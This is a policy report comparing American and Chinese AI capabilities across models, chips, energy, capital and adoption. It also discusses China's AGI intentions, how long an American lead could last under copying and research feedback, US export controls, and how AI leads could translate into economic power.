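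China also spreads its talent across more companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. That makes China less dependent on any one company, but the Chinese companies have to share a limited supply of chips.

The United States has far more money to spend on AI than China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year. If the biggest American technology companies account for $670 billion of that, everyone else combined, including China, will spend about half as much. Nearly all the American money is private. Segal puts private AI investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, and federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

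Chinese AI companies can raise money, but they earn little so far. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and that its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January to $65 billion in July. The July value was about 600 times the 2025 revenue. That may not be absurd, because revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but Z.ai still depends on investors' confidence. Chinese shares overall have done worse. Wang notes that China's main share index fell by 12% between January and mid-November, while the American market rose by around 10%.

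### Domestic adoption

China has at least two advantages in putting AI to use at home. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Wang also thinks China is doing more to coordinate the use of AI across its economy. Beijing's AI+ Initiative promotes this, and the government prioritizes "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

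Optimism and official plans are reasons to expect faster adoption, but they don't establish that Chinese businesses already use AI more than American ones. Wang sees "tremendous energy" among American businesses looking for new uses. Robots that can work outside a controlled setting are still at an early stage, so a country with many conventional factory robots could still be far from building a general-purpose one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% for robots handling objects in one software simulation, but only 12% for real household tasks.

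Figures on the use of particular models are easier to find. China Daily reports that in the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. This traffic is a poor measure of adoption inside China, because developers anywhere can use the service and many of them care about price. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones.

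### The layers compared

In the table, "growing" and "shrinking" describe the leader's advantage.

| Layer | Who leads | By how much | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, in time | United States | About six to nine months in autumn 2026 | Shrank until July; probably growing since |
| Models, in performance | United States | About 3% in October 2026 | Shrinking |
| Installed compute | United States | Five to one in May 2025; roughly seven to one in November 2026 | Growing |
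| Chip production | United States | Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's processing performance in 2026 | Growing |
| Energy | China | About ten times as much capacity added since 2020 | Growing |
| Talent | Split | China trains close to half of top-tier researchers; the United States attracts the most talented | Unclear |
| Capital | United States | $670 billion from its biggest technology companies in 2026, about twice what the rest of the world spends on data centres | Unclear |
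| Domestic adoption | Unsettled | China has more public optimism and closer coordination | Unclear |

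## Is China trying to build AGI first?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government has made building it first a national goal. Its main AI policies are about putting the technology to use. Experts are less confident than they were a year ago that the government isn't trying to build AGI first. In March 2026 the government included AGI in its five-year plan, and in July minutes leaked from a meeting where DeepSeek's founder told investors that AGI was his company's "main quest".

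Whether China is racing to build AGI affects how much an American lead is worth. If Beijing is not racing and breakthroughs are hard to copy, the United States can probably stay ahead in models without an emergency effort. If Beijing is not racing but breakthroughs are easy to copy, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to turn them into cheap commodities, export them and build them into robots. American companies could then make every advance first and still lose much of the benefit.

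Whether China is hurrying towards AGI also affects the debate about safety. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument in the AI industry that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson writes that people often make this argument just after saying they are not experts on China. The argument is weaker if China is not hurrying towards AGI.

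### Adoption first

China's State Council set targets for the AI+ Initiative, the government's main AI policy, in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage". The initiative covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, classrooms and local government paperwork.

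The targets are easier to meet than they sound. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars and wearables, so people could bring China much closer to the targets just by replacing their old phones. The deeper changes the government wants in factories and offices are harder to measure. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicts that the plan won't work.

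The government gives industry particular attention. In January 2026 it issued a separate plan for AI in manufacturing, under which officials will select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" (*Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). The five-year plan for 2026–2030 mostly continues this approach. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds that many of its phrases come almost word for word from the AI+ Initiative.

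DigiChina's *Forum* explains that the plan also restrains local officials, who had been building data centres to meet regional targets with little regard for demand. This is weak evidence that China is not in an all-out race for AGI. A government in such a race probably wouldn't make it harder to build data centres, but the central government could also use its control over where they go to build the very large ones that frontier training needs.

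Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Some prominent people in China say much the same. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China is interested in practical development problems, while Americans are interested in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports both views and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it.

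Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, argues that adopting AI and pursuing AGI are compatible. In a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Lu contrasts an American "model-centric path" with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path", which treats AGI as "a foundational capability that must be embedded into the national development system". On the Chinese path, the state builds computing networks, opens up industries for trials and leaves room for several technical approaches, so China loses less if one of them fails. Lu admits that this requires a lot of coordination and makes the timing of breakthroughs unpredictable. That is a serious weakness in a race, and Lu's account makes most sense if Beijing does not think a few months' delay would be disastrous.

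### What changed in 2026

Lu also writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", but this was no longer quite true by the time the collection came out in June. In the five-year plan, the government says it will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China notes that the term had already come up briefly at a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership.

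Qian seems right, at least for this document, that the Chinese term means AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, which would make the sentence less of a change than it seems. But Qian points out that the plan's next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models", and there would be little reason to list both if they meant the same thing.

Even so, "explore" is a cautious word. Trivium China thinks Beijing may doubt that making current models larger is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The plan is much more forceful about chips. In Euclera's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and other key technologies. It also promises to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but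 lists this under brain science, next to research on brain health.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, argued before the plan came out that Chinese policy was not purely practical. The central government had stressed original innovation in its directives since 2018, local governments had run AGI programmes since 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had classified subfields of AGI. Xi Jinping had also told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. On this view, using AI funds frontier research and builds political support for it, and the research makes China less dependent on foreign technology.

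The local programmes show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but they are weaker evidence that China is racing to build it first. Xi was talking about AI in general, and the programmes often look much like efforts to get industries to adopt AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, for example, describes developers in Wuhan exposing AI systems to the work of real industries, on the theory that AGI will emerge from contact with the whole range of human activity.

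### Robots as a route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists share the Wuhan developers' theory. American laboratories mostly expect AGI to come from AI that writes code and does AI research, with each generation of models helping to build the next. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a loop in which AI learns by acting in the physical world. Developers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images and judge what is happening around it, then give it a body. The system predicts what an action will do, acts, compares the result with the prediction, adjusts itself and tries again.

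Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, prefers this loop because text and other stored data, however plentiful, contain only what humans have already expressed. He thinks AI will need experience of its own to surpass us. China's leadership listens to scientists with this view. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to deal with the physical world and society as well as data, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a meeting chaired by Xi.

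If they are right, robots in Chinese factories are AGI experiments as well as products, and state spending on robotics is also spending on AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) finds that China supports robotics for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and collect data. Qian suspects that the national leadership mainly wants robots to make up for a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce, while scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to AI+ to fit official priorities.

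This makes intentions hard to infer from budgets. It also suggests that many Chinese researchers aren't in a hurry, since physical experience accumulates far more slowly than code. Most policymakers may not share the scientists' theory. According to American Affairs, the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

### What the companies want

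The companies are more openly committed to AGI than the government is. Qian, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* and the experts whom Thompson interviewed describe the aims of five of them:

| Company | What its leaders say | What it is working on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI is the "main quest" | Models that can go on learning after training |
| Moonshot | The goals are AGI and globalisation | Coding agents |
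| Alibaba | AI will surpass humans by learning from the physical world | Models for robots, among much else |
| Z.ai | AGI needs a brain, a body and feedback | Coding agents, with growing investment in robotics |
| MiniMax | AGI has to combine several kinds of input, such as text and images | Models of this kind, and coding agents |

Alibaba's Wu has gone further and called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. In January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Moonshot's chief executive and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

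Some of this is marketing. Zhang gave his account of the loop in an interview shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public. The term "AGI" has also become fashionable outside the laboratories. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai.

DeepSeek is the Chinese company most clearly devoted to AGI. According to the leaked minutes, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that nearly all of its resources would go into finding the limits of machine intelligence, and that it had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. When DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, people expected China's state chip fund to lead the round, but Liang was the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion yuan. South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* explains that this helped him keep control of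 the company's direction. The minutes also record Liang saying that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if the company failed.

The minutes may not be accurate in every detail. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang. But *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, published by The Standard, cites a report by Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, that Liang was putting AGI ahead of profit. DeepSeek also suspended its next funding round days after the comments spread, which suggests they were not forged.

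Liang does not share the enthusiasm for robots, and in the minutes calls AI that simulates the physical world "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. Liang expects AI to solve robotics once it can improve itself, which is close to the American view. Other Chinese laboratories are also working towards AI that improves itself, but describe it differently. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February that AI was generating 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported in 2025 that its system, which it called a "self-evolving closed loop", had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that neither used the usual American term, "recursive self-improvement", or its Chinese equivalent, so analysts who look only for those words will miss such work.

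CNAS considered four interpretations of what is happening in China to judge how far the country is pursuing AGI. It concluded that the Chinese approach might best be understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. CNAS thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be. This assessment seems about right, since China's leaders, scientists and companies want different things. CNAS is still concerned enough to advise Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

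### Choice or necessity

China may be following the United States by choice, which is a sensible strategy for a country that mainly wants economic growth. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most experts believe, but he told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers. In their view, American companies are doing the hard work on security and alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend), and Chinese companies can build on the results. Liang similarly expects the United States to keep its lead in capability for now while China makes AI cheap, as it has done with many manufactured goods.

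The other explanation is that China would race if it had the chips. Liang named access to compute as the main gap between the two countries, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence*. Qian argues that the shortage has even influenced what Chinese researchers believe, because the theory that AGI depends on robots and factories appeals to people who have plenty of both but too few chips. The timing fits too. The government treated AI mainly as frontier research in its 2021–2025 five-year plan, then turned to deployment after the American chip controls of October 2022. But ChatGPT came out the following month and gave every government a reason to think about deployment, so the shift might have happened anyway.

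The two explanations have different implications for export controls. If China is following by choice, extra chips would mostly go to serving customers, which would help it lead in adoption but do little to threaten the American lead in models. If it is following from necessity, extra chips would go into training larger models, and the American lead could shrink quickly.

The best evidence would be how Chinese companies use a large new supply of chips, whether from Huawei or from abroad. Until then, how they divide their existing chips is more informative than what they say. DeepSeek puts research first even while chips are scarce, which suggests it would train bigger models if it could. But Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. If Beijing were determined to reach AGI first, it would probably have directed more of them to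 the lab most committed to that goal. This isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did, as it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

If Beijing decided to race for AGI, it would probably pool chips in one or two laboratories and make a firmer commitment than the five-year plan's "explore". It has set dates and percentages for the adoption of AI agents, but the plan's sentence on AGI has neither.

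## Would a lead last?

A country keeps a lead in AI only while it improves faster than its rivals can copy it. So far, Chinese developers have copied American advances quickly enough to stay within about a year of them. In 2026 AI began to do a substantial share of the research inside American companies, and the US government moved against the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips. Both changes should help the United States, whose lead will probably last at least another year or two. After that, the outcome depends mainly on whether AI-driven research helps the United States more than copying helps China, and no one has measured either effect well.

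### What six months is worth

The faster AI improves, the more a given lag matters. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the pace with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

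Suppose two countries' models follow this path, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every 3.6 months, and one country is six months behind the other. Six months is about 1.67 doublings, so the leading country's models can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long.

| Lag | Doublings | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.67 | about 3 | 8.5 hours |
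| 12 months | 3.33 | about 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 6.67 | about 100 | 16 minutes |

This assumes that both countries improve at the same steady pace, and that a lag measured on general tests also holds for METR's tasks. The doubling time looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Because errors compound, a 10% error would still put the ratio for a 24-month lag anywhere from about 67 to 170.

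An AI that can complete tasks 100 times as long is also not necessarily 100 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

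Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observes among its own staff, and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason to distrust the last column of the table, but it matters less for the ratios, which would not change if American and Chinese models fell short of the benchmark to the same degree.

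### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to learn what already works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step, and showed that it performed better when it had longer to think. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, at about 4% of the price. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek published the model's weights and a detailed account of its training, so developers everywhere could use the method. American developers could combine DeepSeek's efficiency improvements with far more chips. Open publication therefore helps other followers most, but it also helps the leader.

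People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close because of their talent, loopholes in chip controls and large-scale distillation. It sells the models they allegedly copy, so it has an obvious interest in the claim about distillation. Rhodium Group credits DeepSeek with new algorithms, which suggests that copying American outputs doesn't explain all of that progress. A follower can also only distil models it can query, so it can't distil the ones that American companies keep to themselves for months before release.

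Stealing a model's weights would be faster. The thief would get the finished model, but not the means to build the next one. Anthropic says the Chinese government already hacks major corporations. That makes attempts likely, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

The evidence on chips is more concrete. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene was running about 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts last December. If the estimate is right, China has obtained enough restricted chips for about seven data centres of that size, although they are probably scattered among many buyers. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that US officials have been investigating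 Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024.

### What widens a gap

More computing power brings in money, which buys more computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A company that also develops models can use its early computing power to train a better one, which attracts customers and gives its researchers better tools.

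Chinese companies may not be able to make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. This argument serves Anthropic's interests but is hard to dismiss, because an American company can adopt a published Chinese improvement and run it on more hardware.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap further. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents were completing without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, which weakens the comparison because the researchers may have become better at choosing what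 to delegate.

Success also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

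These figures measure tasks, and a company can finish many more tasks without making much faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged, without a controlled experiment, that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Epoch AI has found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check and which the companies have targeted.

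Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". The removal makes the finding harder to judge, and it suggests that followers will have more trouble learning how American companies automate research than DeepSeek had learning from o1.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into steps. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first step. The second is less certain, because researchers of any kind need chips for their experiments. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled with no obvious chip shortage stopping it, but a shortage could still slow it later.

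A chip shortage would slow American companies, but it would probably slow Chinese companies more, since they have perhaps a seventh of the compute. If chips don't matter much, a Chinese company with good enough agents could run the same loop.

### An illustration: when does a gap run away?

A simple model shows how copying and feedback interact. The values below are illustrative, apart from METR's doubling time.

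Let *g* be the gap between leader and follower, counted in doublings of the time horizon. The leader makes *a* doublings a year by its own efforts, and the follower makes *b*. Copying closes a share *c* of the gap each year. The gap then changes at a yearly rate of

*a* − *b* − *c* × *g*

A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so copying narrows a larger gap faster. The gap stops growing when copying narrows it as fast as the leader widens it, at *g* = (*a* − *b*)/*c*.

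METR's doubling time gives *a* = 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33. If *b* and *c* are both 2, the gap settles at 1.33 ÷ 2 = 0.67 doublings, or 2.4 months. The share *c* can exceed 1 because it is a continuous rate, and at 2 copying alone would halve a gap in about four months. If a crackdown on distillation reduces *c* to 1, the leader's gap doubles to 4.8 months and then stops growing.

With the same *a* and *b*, today's lag of six to nine months would imply a *c* of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The lead Anthropic hopes for would require a lower *c*, 0.4 for 12 months and 0.2 for 24, unless chip controls also slowed China's own progress and so reduced *b*.

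Suppose that being ahead speeds up the leader, adding *f* × *g* doublings a year to its progress. If *f* is smaller than *c*, the gap still settles, but at the larger value (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *f*). If *f* equals *c*, the gap grows steadily. If *f* exceeds *c*, the gap grows faster the larger it gets. The dominance doctrine, which holds that the first country to automate AI research pulls permanently ahead, amounts to assuming that *f* will exceed *c*.

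The lead can grow very large and still level off. With *c* = 2 and *f* = 1.5, the gap settles at 2.67 doublings, four times as many as without the feedback, and the leader completes tasks about six times as long as the follower's. But the leader is now improving so fast that it covers those 2.67 doublings in 4.4 months. Someone tracking only the lag in months would see it rise from 2.4 to 4.4 and might miss most of the growth in the capability gap.

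Only the extra research speed that comes from being ahead counts towards *f*, so the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't measure it. They show that better AI speeds up research, but Chinese companies get better AI too, some months later. Kwa (2026), for example, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, a conclusion that others at METR dispute. Even if Kwa is right, MiniMax's researchers may be getting much of the same benefit from their own agents. The model also leaves out sudden events, such as the theft of a finished AI model, which could close most of the gap overnight.

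### US export controls in late 2026

The export controls that the United States began in October 2022 effectively ban the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. They also block China's access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and since December 2024 they have covered the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The main exception was Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip from its Hopper generation. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to sell it to China case by case, subject to security conditions. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped. Reuters'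 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why it stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to end this for large users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the details:

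- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. That is roughly 750 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model.
- Data centres linked to share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across a connected network.
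- Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The same rule formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. This removed the export control on the weights of closed models. The change does little to help thieves, since they would not have applied for a licence anyway, but Washington has now tightened its control of chips while dropping a control on the models trained on them.

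The new rule is already having an effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since it came out, and thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and serving customers from abroad. The rule may also still allow them to rent smaller blocks of chips at unconnected sites. It may change, since companies can comment until January and the administration is divided over how many chips to sell.

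### Do the controls hold China back?

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States will then lose the Chinese market and its leverage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

Some evidence supports this argument. Rhodium Group wrote that by early 2025 policymakers in Washington already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the controls. By then, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had reportedly raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40%. It did this with older machines that foreign suppliers could still service because the Netherlands and Japan had not matched every American restriction.

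The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes a similar case. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes an analyst who says companies planning to run models on the H200 must now revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Another analyst says Huawei and Cambricon processors can already handle many of these tasks. Tao also reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in a year, but that is weak evidence, since most of a manufacturer's capacity can go to ordinary chips.

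The same article's concessions are more telling, because a state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy. One of its experts expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to "persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive, and names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Anthropic adds that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls, since it started its main chip programmes years before them. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's own efforts.

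US chip export controls seem both to hold China back in training frontier models, which takes huge numbers of the best chips, and to hasten its switch to domestic chips for running models, where slower ones will do. The controls therefore make most sense if the important advances come in the next few years. If those advances are a decade away, a Chinese industry that no longer needs American suppliers could matter more than a few extra months of lead today.

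When Chinese models come close to American ones, supporters of the controls blame smuggling, rented chips and distillation, so almost no result would count as a failure of the controls. The new rule makes their view easier to test. If rented chips did much to help China keep up, its lag should grow noticeably in 2027.

### "Then what?"

Supporters of a race often skip the question of what a country would do with a lead of a year or two. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, considers a country that reaches AGI a year before China. The winner's success would prove that AGI was possible, reveal a good deal about how to build it, and give every rival a reason to hurry. Branwen considers what the winner could do next. It could sabotage or attack Chinese AI programmes, but it probably wouldn't be willing to. It could share the technology, which would give up the lead. Or it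 could enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived, though the purpose of the race would then be unclear.

Branwen compares a lead in AGI to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The United States raced to build the bomb before Germany, and once it had, the Soviet Union was bound to want one too. The only plan that might have kept the monopoly was a nuclear attack on Moscow, which was never going to happen.

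The lead need not run out if *f* exceeds *c*, because the winner's advantage then grows while its rivals are still catching up. But nobody has shown that the feedback is strong enough for this. Branwen's point about rivals is another objection, because a country that starts racing in earnest raises its own *b*.

Anthropic has a different answer, which doesn't require a permanent lead. It thinks a large advantage would help the United States get China to cooperate on AI safety, and would let American companies test their models properly instead of rushing to release them. This is plausible, but a temporary lead only helps in bargaining if the talks finish before the lead ends. China might also prefer to wait, since its position would improve as it caught up.

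In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. Branwen anticipates something like this and calls asking the AGIs for an idea "an unserious response". This criticism seems too quick for technical problems. It is fairer for political ones, because the systems could only recommend options that Branwen has already listed, and leaders would still have to be willing to carry them out.

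I think the best reply is the example of Firefox, whose developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025 after Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos Preview. They needed a few months to repair their software before attackers had a similar model, but they didn't need to stop anyone else from building one. A country could use a lead in the same way to secure its power grid, banks and hospitals, and it would keep the benefit after rivals caught up. But this is a stronger argument for a head start than for a race, because racing may also give attackers such a model sooner.

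## How would a lead in AI become national power?

A lead in AI becomes national power only when a country uses it, which requires things a better model doesn't supply, such as factories, trained staff and public consent. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects at home. These would work at very different speeds. A model that is better at hacking can matter within weeks, while growth large enough to change the ranking of the great powers would take years even on optimistic forecasts. The most extreme claim, that the leader could disarm all its rivals, has the weakest support, because the leader would have to defeat nuclear forces designed to survive an attack.

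### Economic growth

Better models let firms automate more work, which raises output, and a government can tax the extra output to pay for weapons, research and foreign aid. Forecasts of the extra output vary widely. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, cites modelling by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, or about 26% growth a year. The modelling assumes that AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Epoch AI has found that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, which would put such a run about five years away. If AGI needs much more compute, or money and electricity run short first, the doubling will come later or not at all.

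In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they expect long and variable delays before new abilities show up in GDP. They suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline.

These forecasts imply very different balances of power. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 2.5% a year without AI. After a decade, the other would be 21% larger than the first if it grew at 4.5% a year, and more than three times as large if it grew at 15%.

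*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, covers most of this range with a single economic model. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year.

Growth can also stall when the AI is excellent. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that mass automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, which might then be too small to fund further AI innovation. Physical work also needs robots, and in *The Robotics Bottleneck*, Pethokoukis (2026) thinks the commercial use of humanoid robots is only just beginning.

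### Invention or diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, whether or not they invented them first. These technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they change most industries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book, describes the historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had a large class of engineers, whom trade associations connected with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the top chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers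 spread faster and further through the American economy and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

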